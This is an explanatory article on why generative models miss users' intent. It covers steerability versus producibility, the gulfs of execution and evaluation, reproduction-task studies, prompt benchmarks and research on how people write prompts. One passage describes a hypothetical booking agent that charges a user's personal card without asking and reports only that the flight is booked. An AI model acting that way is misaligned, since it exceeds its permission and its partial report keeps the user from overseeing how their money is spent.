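# Closing the gap between what users intend and what generative models produce

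## What stands between a user's goal and a model's output

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, code, music or video, usually in response to a request typed in ordinary language. Developers train it on a very large collection of existing examples, and the best current models produce professionally polished work. Even so, a user who wants something specific may not be able to get it from the model. Two fields have worked on this problem: human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers, and AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

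The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, a January 2025 report on who counts as the author of machine-made work, gives an example of how an output can differ from a detailed prompt. The Office asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for a professional photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in wet, foggy weather. The prompt, forty-odd words long, also specified the framing, the light, the colour grading and some "highly detailed wood". The image showed a cat with glasses and a pipe, but the detailed wood was missing. The prompt had not specified the cat's breed, coat, pose or expression, or the human hand that held the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a much different cat.

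The Office seems to have had no particular cat in mind. But suppose the user had been an illustrator who wanted a fat grey Persian sitting upright in a wing chair and scowling over the top of the page. Someone who just wanted an amusing picture could have stopped at the first attempt, but the illustrator would have a handsome picture of the wrong cat. A newer model might well include the wood and leave out the hand, but the breed would still be a guess.

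The *target* is the one picture, or narrow set of pictures, that the illustrator would accept. A *detail* is any separable property of the target, such as the breed or the scowl. A *default* is whatever the model supplies for a detail that the user left unstated.

### One prompt, many outputs

A *prompt* is the request that a user gives a model. It is usually text, though many systems also accept pictures or sound. A prompt picks out a range of outputs, some more likely than others, so a disappointing result may be one of the outputs the prompt allows rather than a mistake in carrying it out. *Self-Evaluation Unlocks Any-Step Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives the standard notation, in which the model learns a probability distribution p(x | c), where x is an output and c is a condition such as the prompt. *Sampling* means drawing one output from that distribution.

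In image generators the mechanics are fairly easy to follow. Most current ones are diffusion models, according to *Premier* (2026), a paper on fitting image generators to personal taste. During training, the developers' software takes a real picture x₀ and a field of random noise ε, something like the static on an old television, and mixes them in the proportion

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε,

with t anywhere between 0 (all picture) and 1 (all noise). The model receives the mixture, the value of t and a prompt that goes with the picture, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction that leads from picture to noise. Generation runs this backwards. As *NanoFLUX* (2026) sets out, it begins by drawing fresh noise. The system then takes a series of small steps away from noise, and the model works out each step with the prompt as one of its inputs, until a picture is left.

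The finished picture depends on both the prompt and the starting noise, which is fixed by a number called the *seed*. The Copyright Office notes that users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, can set the seed to get nearly the same picture each time they repeat a prompt. But Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* that a person who wants a certain image typically doesn't know which seed would lead to it.

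Language models get their variety differently. They generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, they compute a probability for every possible next token, then usually draw one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can change all the text that follows.

If T is the set of outputs a user would accept, the chance that a single draw succeeds is the probability that p(x | c) assigns to T. For someone who wants any amusing cat, T is so large that nearly every draw lands in it. The illustrator's T is tiny, and a prompt of forty-odd words that never mentions a Persian does little to make it more likely.

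It also resolves an apparent disagreement among commenters to the Copyright Office. The Intellectual Property Owners Association argued that someone who asks for a cityscape under water will get one. Universal Music Group pointed to a music generator that warns its users that text, however detailed, cannot fully define a piece of music. Both seem right, since the association was talking about the kind of output and the warning is about the particular output.

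### Intent, request and output

From here on, *intent* means what the user wants from the output, including what they have not said or have not yet decided. The request is the part they put into the prompt. The two can differ greatly even when the user is articulate. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who types "Write a toast for Taylor". The person may have in mind a warm five-minute speech for a best friend's retirement party, with a joke and good wishes for the golf course. The prompt includes none of these details and would fit a wedding equally well. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) gives a programming example, "Write a TODO app", which does not specify the programming language, the devices the app should run on or what it should be able to do. Both are *underspecified requests*, meaning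 that they fit several different outputs, only some of which the user would accept.

Users should often write more, but they can't write down what they haven't yet decided. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on AI agents, argues that intent is rarely complete in real use, since people may not know exactly what they want until they see what the system produces, and they change their minds as they go. The illustrator, for example, may have decided on the scowl without thinking about the slippers.

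The output can also differ from the request. In the Copyright Office's example image, the breed missed the user's intent because the prompt didn't specify it, but the wood did so even though it was in the prompt. Both failures look the same to the user, yet adding detail to the prompt would reliably fix only the first. Some systems also add a step between the request and the output. The Copyright Office notes that ChatGPT automatically wrote its own detailed prompts for the image model DALL·E 3, so the image model didn't receive the user's exact words.

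Sometimes the model cannot produce what the user wants. A model's *producible set* is everything it can generate, and users cannot get an output outside that set however well they write the prompt. Vafa and colleagues distinguish this limit from *steerability*, which is how close users with a specific goal can bring a model to the best output it can produce.

### Why a willing model can still fail

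None of these failures requires a model with bad aims. That matters because much of the work on alignment is about aims. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) gave a well-known definition: an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he called this property by the more specific name *intent alignment*.

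Christiano emphasizes the word "trying". Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, though it is mistaken about what that is. On this view, learning more about H would make A a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

Much the same is true when H is the illustrator. A model with flawless motives still can't know about the Persian if the illustrator never mentions it. It can guess well, perhaps from earlier work the illustrator has shown it, or it can ask. Christiano's definition covers asking. An aligned system would decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how important the choice is to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. It might misjudge that too, and fail to ask when it should have.

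Christiano acknowledges that the definition is imprecise. It is unclear what a "motive" would be in an AI system (one may well doubt that an image generator is trying to do anything), and Christiano finds the phrase "what H wants" more troublesome still. The definition is useful in the illustrator's case mostly because it deliberately sets aside "understanding what humans want" as a separate problem from building a machine that is motivated to find out. The illustrator's trouble lies almost entirely in the problem of understanding.

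### The loop and its two gulfs

A user typically forms a goal and expresses it to the model, the model generates an output, and the user checks the output against the goal. If the output falls short, the user tries again, possibly with a goal that has since changed.

Subramonyam and colleagues start from a more detailed version of this loop, which the cognitive scientist Donald Norman developed for computer systems in general. It has seven stages: establish a goal, form an intention, specify a sequence of actions, carry it out, perceive what the system did, interpret it, and evaluate it against the goal. (An intention in this scheme is a concrete plan that serves a goal, so it is narrower than intent.) Subramonyam and colleagues argue that designers of ordinary software could mostly take the second stage for granted and concentrate on controls such as buttons. A prompt box has few controls,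 and most of what the user does there is state the intention, so the second stage becomes the hard one.

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps where such loops go wrong. The *gulf of execution* is the gap between a person's goals and the terms in which the system needs to receive them. The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge it. In the paper's example of the second gulf, an operator wants to control how fast the water level in a tank rises, but the gauge shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it for a while and calculate the rate in their head. The field still uses both concepts, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the foundations for design.

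For the gulf of execution, Hutchins and colleagues ask whether a person can say what they want in the system's language, and whether they can say it concisely. Plain English works very well on both counts for a cat in a robe, but badly for the exact tilt of the cat's head. The same paper compares a piano, which is more direct for sounding a middle C because the player only has to find the key, with a violin, which is more direct for adding vibrato because the player's hand is on the string. How direct an interface is therefore depends on the task. A prompt is much more like the piano, since it easily produces a well-formed result but makes the nuances hard to control.

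The 1985 paper argues that as computer languages come closer to the user's own terms, they become easier to use for the tasks they suit but lose generality. Prompts appear to escape this trade-off, since they can be short, in everyday words, and about anything. The drawback now seems to lie in the defaults, because a few words on an unlimited range of subjects must leave most details for the model to fill in. Subramonyam and colleagues accordingly think that language models have narrowed the gulf of execution and may have widened the gulf of evaluation. They add a "gulf of envisioning", the distance between a first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model will make of it.

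### Agreeing on what, agreeing on how, and checking

The two gulfs date from a time when people used computers by invoking operations, such as deleting a word or drawing a line. Terry and colleagues observe that the user of a generative model instead describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the machine. They therefore revise the framework to describe three kinds of *interactive alignment*.

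*Specification alignment* is agreement between the user and the system on what the outcome should be. It addresses the new form of the gulf of execution. A coding assistant asked for a TODO app might first reply that it will write one in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items. The user can then object before the assistant writes any code. The assistant can also raise a problem, such as being unable to write in the language requested.

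*Process alignment* is agreement on how the system produces its result, for instance which software libraries it uses. This can be awkward for images, because diffusion models start from noise, unlike painters. A case from Long and Chilton suggests that process can matter even when the result is good. A user asks an agent to book a flight. The company payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card, which it finds saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked. The user got the flight they asked for but would have wanted a say in which card was charged.

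*Evaluation alignment*, which corresponds to the gulf of evaluation, means helping users check and, where possible, understand the output. People can look over a picture in seconds, but a program of several hundred lines takes longer to check. To help, the system might add comments, explain the code in plain language or run it in a sealed test environment so that the user can watch what it does.

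The word "alignment" has changed meaning. Christiano uses it to describe what a system is trying to do, while Terry and colleagues use it for something that a user and a system achieve together during use. By the second definition, the assistant who comes home with apples is not aligned. Long and Chilton keep the same three parts as the core of their scheme and add two that develop over months: how an agent adapts to its user, and how the user's trust and expectations adjust to the agent.

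No one in this literature wants every detail settled before a model acts. Terry and colleagues say this would be cumbersome when a wrong attempt has little consequence, and that it is often quicker to generate something and correct it. When an action is expensive, dangerous or irreversible, they want the system to confirm its interpretation of the request first. Generating a picture of a cat therefore requires less discussion beforehand than charging someone's credit card.

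Four remedies are in use, and many products combine them. In *selection*, the system generates several outputs and the user chooses one. Midjourney, for example, returns a set of images and then offers variations on the one the user picks. In *revision*, the user responds to an output by changing the prompt or asking for an alteration, which the Copyright Office likened to "re-rolling" the dice. With a *clarifying question*, the system asks about something the request left open, such as whether a slightly more expensive flight from the nearer airport would be acceptable. *Structured control* gives the user an input with a fixed form and effect, such as a slider, a mask or a sketch. In one work that the Copyright Office registered, the artist had supplied a hand-drawn face among roses, and the outline of the face and the position of four leaves were still clearly visible in the finished image.

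## Measuring whether users can reach a chosen target

A more capable generator can produce a larger set of outputs, but it may be no easier to steer. Vafa and colleagues devised a way to measure steerability on its own. They point out that the usual scores for image generators measure how realistic or varied the pictures are, not whether a user can get a particular picture from the model.

### Splitting the shortfall

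Let X be the set of all possible outputs (all possible pictures, say), including those no model can make. Let S, the model's producible set, be the subset of X that the model can produce. A *reward function* r gives each output x a number, r(x), for how well it would serve a particular user on a particular occasion. The illustrator's r gives a high number to a scowling grey Persian and a low one to a cheerful tabby. Let h be the output the user ends up with after working with the model. Since the model made h, it belongs to S.

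Write r*(X) for the highest reward that anything in X would bring, and r*(S) for the highest reward that anything in S would bring. The user's shortfall is r*(X) − r(h), the difference between the ideal output and the one they got. Subtracting r*(S) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged and gives

r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)].

The first bracket is the *producibility gap*, which is what the user loses because the model can't make the ideal output. The second is the *steerability gap*, which is what they lose because they didn't get the best output the model can make. Neither gap can be negative.

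Suppose the illustrator scores pictures out of 10, and the perfect picture would get a 10. The best picture that model A can make is a 9, but the illustrator only manages to get a 4 from it. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 5. Model B's best picture is only a 6, but the model is easy to direct and the illustrator gets a 5 from it, so the gaps are 4 and 1. The illustrator gets a better picture from model B, even though model A can make better pictures.

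Because h depends on the interface, the number of attempts and the user's skill, two people with the same goal may get different outputs from the same model. The steerability gap therefore describes people and a model together, and measuring it takes many people and many goals.

### Taking the target from the model itself

The steerability gap is hard to measure directly because the reward function is in the user's head, and finding the best output in S would mean searching through more pictures than anyone could look at.

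Vafa and colleagues get around both difficulties by choosing the goal themselves. They have the model generate an output g, show g to a person, and ask that person to make the same model produce it again. This is a *reproduction task*. The instruction supplies a reward function,

r(x) = −d(g, x),

where d is the distance between two outputs as other people judge it. An output is at distance zero from itself, so the highest possible reward is 0, and g earns it. The model has just made g, so g is certainly in S. It follows that r*(X) and r*(S) are both 0 and the producibility gap disappears. What remains is the steerability gap, 0 − r(h), which equals d(g, h). To measure it, the experimenters only need to ask other people how far the result is from the target.

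If a target image doesn't come from the model itself, the model may be unable to produce it. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which people using DALL·E 3 got closer to their target images than people using the older DALL·E 2. About half of the improvement came from the better model and about half from the way users adapted their prompts to it. The experiment did not limit the targets to images the model could make, so a low score could reflect the model's limits or the user's difficulty in steering it.

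### The image study

Vafa and colleagues ran the reproduction task on ten image generators released between 2022 and 2024: two versions of DALL·E, four of Stable Diffusion, two of Flux, plus Ideogram and Photon. To create each target, they gave the model a random caption from a large collection of image descriptions. They then showed the picture, without the caption or the seed, to someone from Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys.

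The 277 participants worked on 554 targets between them and made five attempts at each. They saw the model's picture after every prompt and could change the wording before trying again. A separate group of people rated the resulting 2,770 pairs of target and attempt.

Raters mainly judged how satisfied they would be if they had wanted the target and got the generated picture instead. They called 60% of the pictures unsatisfactory, and would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with only 10%. These figures cover all five attempts, including first tries, though further attempts helped only modestly. Photon scored highest on a separate ten-point similarity rating and DALL·E 2 lowest, but most of the differences were small. Larger versions of a model did only marginally better than smaller ones.

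A picture can miss the target because the prompt described it badly or because the model didn't follow the prompt. Vafa and colleagues also had people judge whether each prompt better described the target or the picture the model made from that prompt. The judges chose the target for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts. The researchers call this *prompt-output misalignment* and take it as evidence that models often fail to produce what people describe even when capable of it.

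The figure of 54% means that the model's picture illustrated the user's prompt no better than the target did, even though the model made the picture from that prompt. It doesn't mean that the models disobeyed 54% of the prompts, because a vague prompt such as "a vineyard at sunset" might fit both pictures equally well, and raters would then be choosing more or less at random. The figures for individual models ranged from 45% to 64% on first prompts, with standard errors of six or seven percentage points, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

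### The headline study

When the target is text, participants could cheat by typing it out and telling the model to repeat it. Vafa and colleagues prevented this in a smaller study of language models. They had a model rewrite real news headlines, each in a particular style and tone. Participants saw both versions and had five attempts to write instructions that would turn the original into the rewrite, without using any word that appeared only in the rewrite.

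In one case the original headline was "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" and the target was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant asked for something like a scientific article with some skepticism, and the model returned "Recent Analysis Suggests Novel Patterns in Gandolfini Heir's Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination". This was fairly close to the target and contained several of the banned words. The participant then asked for a more artistic opening and a hint of the artist's high-pitched voice, presumably to get at "Sopranos". By the fifth attempt the headline was "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", which got the son's first name right but lost most of the rest of the target.

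The study used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, with 62 participants and 118 target headlines. Another 70 people supplied the ratings and were "very satisfied" only 17% of the time. Their average rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, about halfway between satisfied and unsatisfied, and ratings differed very little between the five models.

The ban makes the task rather artificial, because someone who wants the word "progeny" in a headline can normally just type it. The result is more relevant to users who would recognise the right headline but can't yet put it into words, as is common for writers. It doesn't show that language models fail five times out of six when users know the wording they want.

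### Why perfect steerability is worth nothing by itself

A model that produces the same picture every time is easy to build and perfectly steerable. Every user gets the best output in its producible set, because that set contains only one output. The steerability gap is therefore always zero, even though the producibility gap is enormous for nearly everyone.

Vafa and colleagues showed a milder form of this trade-off by restricting the seeds of one Stable Diffusion model. They compared the default version, which chooses among about 4.3 billion seeds, with versions limited to one, two or three. In the one-seed version, every attempt started from the same noise as the target, so a participant who entered the original caption would have reproduced the target. In the two-seed version, each attempt was equally likely to start from the target's noise or from one other field of noise.

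To measure how much each version could still produce, they took pictures from other families of model and looked for the closest match the restricted generator could make. Searching every prompt is impossible, so they had a language model write slight variations of each picture's caption and tried up to 30 combinations of caption and seed. They did this for 50 pictures per version.

With fewer seeds allowed, participants got closer to their targets, but the generator got worse at matching pictures from elsewhere. The measurement of matching is rough because 30 tries are unlikely to find the best match. Still, the direction of the change is what the decomposition predicts. A company could improve its steerability score by making its model less varied, so the score means little without a measure of producibility.

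Developers can avoid the trade-off by building a better model instead of weakening an existing one. For example, DALL·E 3 is more sophisticated than DALL·E 2, and people were no worse at steering it.

### How far to trust the reproduction task

Copying a visible picture is an unusual use of an image generator. It is harder than ordinary use in that the participant has to match a single target. An illustrator who wants a particular cat would accept many different pictures of it, but a participant can lose marks for a small detail such as the fold of a newspaper. The task is also easier in one way, because the participant can see the whole target and has nothing left to decide, unlike a user who starts with a vague wish.

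There is no reason to think these two differences cancel out, so the 60% figure isn't a reliable estimate of the share of ordinary users who are disappointed. The satisfaction question helps a little with the first difference, because raters could call an image satisfactory even if it didn't quite match the target, but they were still judging images they had no use for. Nothing in the study addresses the second difference, and neither does the mathematics, which assumes that the user's reward function stays the same throughout.

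Because the seed is hidden, even the caption that produced the target would give a different picture when run with fresh noise, so some of the distance between target and attempt can't be removed by any wording. Real users face the same limit. Vafa and colleagues also ran a version in which participants could choose their own seeds, on every model except the two versions of DALL·E, which don't offer the option. The average on an automatic similarity score, where higher means closer, was 0.674 with a choice of seed and 0.672 without, which is not a significant difference.

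This check answers only part of the objection, because participants had billions of seeds to choose from and practically no chance of finding the target's. It shows that a seed control is little use to people who don't know what to set it to, but the restriction experiment suggests that the seed itself still matters a good deal. Scoring the original captions when the model runs them again with fresh seeds would give a realistic upper limit on what a participant could achieve.

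In the game behind the earlier paper *ArtWhisperer* (2023), players steered an older version of Stable Diffusion toward a target picture with two prompts, one for what the picture should contain and one for what it should leave out. The seed stayed fixed, so any change between attempts came from the words. *ArtWhisperer* defines steerability as the expected number of attempts a player needs. This measure is closer to the effort a user feels, though most people don't use these models with a fixed seed.

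*GenCtrl*, a 2026 toolkit, takes a theoretical approach, treating the exchange between a person and a model as a control process. It estimates the model's *controllable set*, the outputs that a dialogue can produce. Given enough samples, the estimate is very probably within a stated margin of error. Such an estimate could in principle divide the steerability gap further. Suppose model A can produce an output that scores 9, the best possible wording would reliably score 7, and the illustrator scored 4. Better wording could then recover three of the five lost points, and the other two would need some other means of control.

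Similarity is also hard to judge. To help raters use the ten-point scale consistently, Vafa and colleagues showed them all five attempts at a target in sequence and included exact copies of the target, so that everyone saw what a 10 looked like. They also scored the pictures with two neural networks: DreamSim, which is designed to match human judgments of similarity, and CLIP, which turns each picture into a list of numbers that software can compare with another picture's. Both networks' scores broadly matched the raters'. All three measures ranked DALL·E 2 last, but DreamSim ranked one of the Flux models first, while the human raters and CLIP ranked Photon first. This agreement seems good enough to support the general finding that people fall well short of their targets. It is weaker support for a claim about any one picture, because a small detail, such as a cat's scowl, may matter more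 to an illustrator than everything else in the frame.

### Newer models

Image generators have improved a good deal since the models in this study. GenEval, a test from 2023, checks simple requirements such as whether the right objects are present in the right colours. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. A user who asks for a red car next to two dogs will now usually get that image. The paper also cites a strict score of 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 on GenExam, a harder test with prompts from subjects such as biology, history and music.

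Hu and colleagues put together 801 very hard prompts, with requirements that a program can check, to find where the best models still fail. One asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Another asks for 23 dice whose visible numbers add up to 131. The grading starts with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice in the picture, and a picture that fails any of them scores zero. For the hard questions, a vision model draws a box around each die and notes its number, and a script counts the dice and adds the numbers. The *strict score* is the percentage of tasks in which the picture passes every question. The *relaxed score* gives partial credit.

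| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, after GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the prompt | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with the original prompt | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |

Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among the image generators. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, beat it by writing a web page whose code draws the scene, though the results were less attractive. Hu and colleagues chose these prompts because they are hard, so a strict score of 23.9 doesn't mean the model gets three quarters of everyday requests wrong.

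The two rows for GPT-Image-2.5 are the interesting ones here. The image model is the same in both, so its producible set is too. Yet its strict score more than doubled when another OpenAI language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts. GPT-Image-2.5 must have been able to make many of the pictures that it failed to make from the original wording. In the terms of the decomposition, that part of its failure was a steerability gap. (The grader drops tasks that it can't score reliably, so the two runs may not cover exactly the same prompts, but that probably doesn't account for a difference of 18 points.)

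The gain varied widely between types of prompt. On prompts that require some working out, such as the dice, the strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the language model worked out suitable numbers and wrote them into the prompt. On spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. A second rewriting model, built specifically to improve image prompts, made almost no difference overall.

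Strict prompt-following only concerns the step from request to output. *AtelierEval* (2026) is the closest thing to a newer reproduction test for the step from target to prompt, and it measures the skill of whoever writes the prompt. In 120 of its 360 tasks, the prompter sees a target image and has one try to write a prompt that would reproduce it, with no chance to see the result and revise. The researchers tested 48 people, half of them novices, along with eight AI models that can read images, and ran the prompts on four image generators.

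The prompters ranked consistently across all four generators, so putting a picture into words seems to be a general skill that users still need even with a good generator. Generators with a built-in language model that rewrites the user's prompt narrowed the differences in how good the pictures looked. But when an outside AI model had already planned the prompt in detail, this rewriting led to worse results on checkable requirements in several settings, because the two layers of reasoning conflicted. This conflict did not occur in the reproduction tasks.

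*AtelierEval* can't replace the study by Vafa and colleagues because it uses the same target images for all four generators, with no guarantee that each generator can make them. This mixes the two gaps together again. No one seems to have published a repeat of the original experiment, with targets from the model itself, on 2026 image generators. People would probably do better now than in 2025, at least where the old models ignored part of the prompt, but it is hard to say by how much.

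*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) tests language models without banning any words. It describes both the user's goal and the model's text as points in a space whose dimensions are properties of the writing, such as reading difficulty. A goal might be to make a passage much easier to read and leave its other properties alone. The gap between the two points shows how far the model missed and in which direction. In rewriting tasks, Chang and colleagues found that current models also changed properties that the user hadn't asked them to change. Better prompts, choosing the best of several outputs and further training all helped to varying degrees, but these side effects remained a problem with all three.

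## How people form and express what they want

Participants in a reproduction task can see the target, but someone who opens a chatbot usually has only a goal, such as getting through a speech on Saturday, and has to work out what output would meet it. *Beyond Prompts* (2024) cites an analysis of user data in which the most common source of dissatisfaction was how well language models understood users' intent. The models cause some of these problems, but many arise while users are still working out what to ask for and writing the prompt.

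### The gulf of envisioning

A person writing a toast for Taylor by hand would plan it, put the plan into words and reread the result, moving back and forth between these activities. Subramonyam and colleagues take this description from a psychological model of writing. They point out that with a language model, the user can type the goal and go straight to judging a finished speech without planning one. They divide the resulting gulf of envisioning into three gaps.

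The *capability gap* concerns what to have the model do. A language model trained on many toasts can supply a structure and some golf jokes, but not the story of how Taylor got the job. The speaker has to realise this and provide the story. They also have to decide in advance things they would normally work out while writing, such as whether the joke comes before the thanks. People find this hard even with tasks they know well. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. People leave out steps because they have no half-made sandwich in front of them as a reminder.

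Even a speaker who has planned the whole toast still faces the *instruction gap*, the difficulty of finding words that have the intended effect. They could ask for a "funny" or a "punchy" speech, and tell the model to write as Taylor's best friend or as the host of the party. Each choice would produce a different speech, and the speaker can't easily predict which they would like.

The toast that comes back is warm and competent, and it mentions golf. Someone who typed only "Write a toast for Taylor" and had no plan for it has little to compare the result with, so they can't tell whether the model could do better or what to ask for next. Subramonyam and colleagues call this the *intentionality gap*. It differs from the older gulf of evaluation, where the trouble lies in what the system displays, because the speaker can read the toast easily but doesn't have a clear idea of what it should have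 been.

Skipping the plan is often sensible, because planning takes effort and the first toast the model writes may be good enough to read out. Subramonyam and colleagues expect planning to be worth the effort when the user wants something better than adequate, because reading drafts and rewriting prompts also take time, and people tend to get attached to the first draft they see.

The paper's argument is theoretical. It builds on older research in psychology and design and includes no experiment on users. Ziems and colleagues still listed the gulf as a core challenge in 2026, but the evidence they cite that people struggle to write prompts is from 2023.

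### What non-experts do with a prompt

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied ten people without AI expertise who were asked to improve a chatbot by rewriting its prompt. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and was supposed to talk a user through a recipe.

Participants could use the researchers' software to test their prompts systematically, but they mostly worked by trial and error. They chatted with the bot until it did something they disliked, added an instruction to stop it, and tried again. They tended to assume that the instruction had worked if the bot stopped, and that the model couldn't do what they were asking if it didn't. Neither conclusion is reliable, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently the next time, and an instruction that fixes one conversation may make another worse.

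Participants also instructed the bot much as they would a person. They preferred telling it what to do over showing it examples of good dialogue, although examples often worked better with GPT-3. This is understandable, since people get nearly all their experience of giving instructions in plain English from dealing with other people, and the bot replied in fluent English.

The study had only ten participants and used GPT-3, an obsolete model, so its evidence is limited. Current models follow direct instructions far better than GPT-3 did, so talking to them as one would to a capable colleague is now a reasonable way to start. Judging a prompt from one output is still a mistake, and people may be more tempted to do it with a better model because the first output is more likely to look right.

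### One thing, many words

Even people who know exactly what they want will describe it differently. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer, Gomez and Dumais collected the words people spontaneously used for things in five areas where computers might help them. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. If a designer picked one favourite word for each command, as designers commonly did, new users would guess wrong 80 to 90% of the time in many ordinary situations.

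Brennan (1996) reports in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* that people who wanted to remove a file might try "delete", "erase", "kill", "omit" or "trash". Allowing as many as 20 synonyms for a command raised the chance of agreement to only about 80% and made the words ambiguous. In a program with just 25 commands, two people who used the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time.

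Language models have largely solved the problem of synonyms, so a user can ask one to erase, bin or get rid of a paragraph. But two people can still mean different things by the same word, and a larger vocabulary doesn't fix that. An illustrator who asks for a "grumpy" character may want slightly narrowed eyes and get a cartoon frown.

People cope with this in conversation because the listener can respond. In a 1986 experiment by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, pairs of students worked on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of twelve abstract figures. One student described the figures so that the other could put them in the right order, and each pair did this six times. The describer used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that referring to something is a joint effort, in which the speaker proposes a description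 and the listener accepts it or helps to change it.

Brennan and Clark later tested how long such agreements last. Pairs who couldn't see each other matched picture cards, including several fish, so they needed phrases such as "the rainbow fish". When the next set had only one fish, "fish" would have been enough, but people kept the same term as before 46 to 52% of the time. They were more likely to switch to the short word with a new partner. The chance that two different pairs would use the same term for the same object was only 10%.

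People pick up words from computers too. In two more experiments that Brennan describes, participants believed they were questioning a database. If someone typed "college" and the system used "school" in its answer, they switched to "school" the next time in 37% of cases, even though the system had understood them. If the system first asked whether they meant "school", they switched in 94% of cases. With a spoken version, they switched in 58% of cases when the system just used the other word and 88% when it asked first.

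These results suggest that users would learn a system's vocabulary fairly quickly if they saw the system use it. An image generator that returns only a picture doesn't show them any of that vocabulary. The illustrator can see that the cat looks wrong, but can't tell whether "grumpy" was the cause or what to write instead. A chatbot can at least answer in words, although Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024), in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, noted that language models were still poor at *grounding*, which means establishing what both sides of a conversation know and mean.

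### Three reasons for silence

The illustrator's prompt left out three details for different reasons. The illustrator always draws Persians, so took the breed for granted. The expression was supposed to be cross but somewhat dignified, which the illustrator would recognize on sight but couldn't fully describe. The illustrator hadn't decided whether to include slippers. In all three cases, the prompt gives the model no information about the missing detail.

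In the 1960s, the librarian and information scientist Robert Taylor drew a related distinction between four levels of need, which Aliannejadi and colleagues apply to language models. The first is a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't express, the second is a conscious need that they can't fully put into words, the third is a need they can state clearly, and the fourth is the "compromised" version they submit, trimmed to suit what they think the system can handle. Slippers belong near the first level and the scowl at the second. The breed doesn't fit the scheme well, because the illustrator could easily have stated it but never thought it necessary.

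#### Taking a detail for granted

Research on language has found that underspecification, or leaving things unsaid, is common, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Saying only what the listener needs is considerate, but it requires a good guess about what the listener will fill in.

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. The students saw a few examples of what a small program should return, then described the program in plain English so that a model could write it. One task was to total a grocery bill and add tax. A student explained the multiplication and the tax correctly, but the code failed because the first example required 15.44 and the arithmetic gives 15.4401. The student had not mentioned rounding to two decimal places, presumably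 because shops always do it. Adding that instruction to the prompt fixed the program.

Experienced teachers listed the pieces of information, or "clues", that each task seemed to require. The program worked 86% of the time when a student's last prompt contained every clue, and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Some of that difference comes from how the teachers made the lists, which they based partly on what successful prompts contained. The way students got stuck is more informative. Some kept returning to a failure they had already seen, and in most of these loops they reworded what was in the prompt while a clue was still missing. Of the attempts that included such a loop, 30% succeeded, compared with 72% of the others.

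Professional developers also leave requirements out of their prompts. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prompt for a travel assistant that covers tone, budget and dietary needs but never mentions visas. They argue that developers expect a model to fill such gaps with common sense, as a person would.

To see how well this works, they collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 and checked whether outputs from GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or early 2025, met the others anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for those that apply under certain conditions,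 such as warning a traveller about bad weather. Conditional requirements are also easy for a developer to overlook, because a test on a sunny destination won't reveal that the weather warning is missing.

Models had more trouble following prompts that stated every requirement. They followed single requirements 98.7% of the time on average, but when a prompt contained 19, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Newer models can probably handle longer lists.

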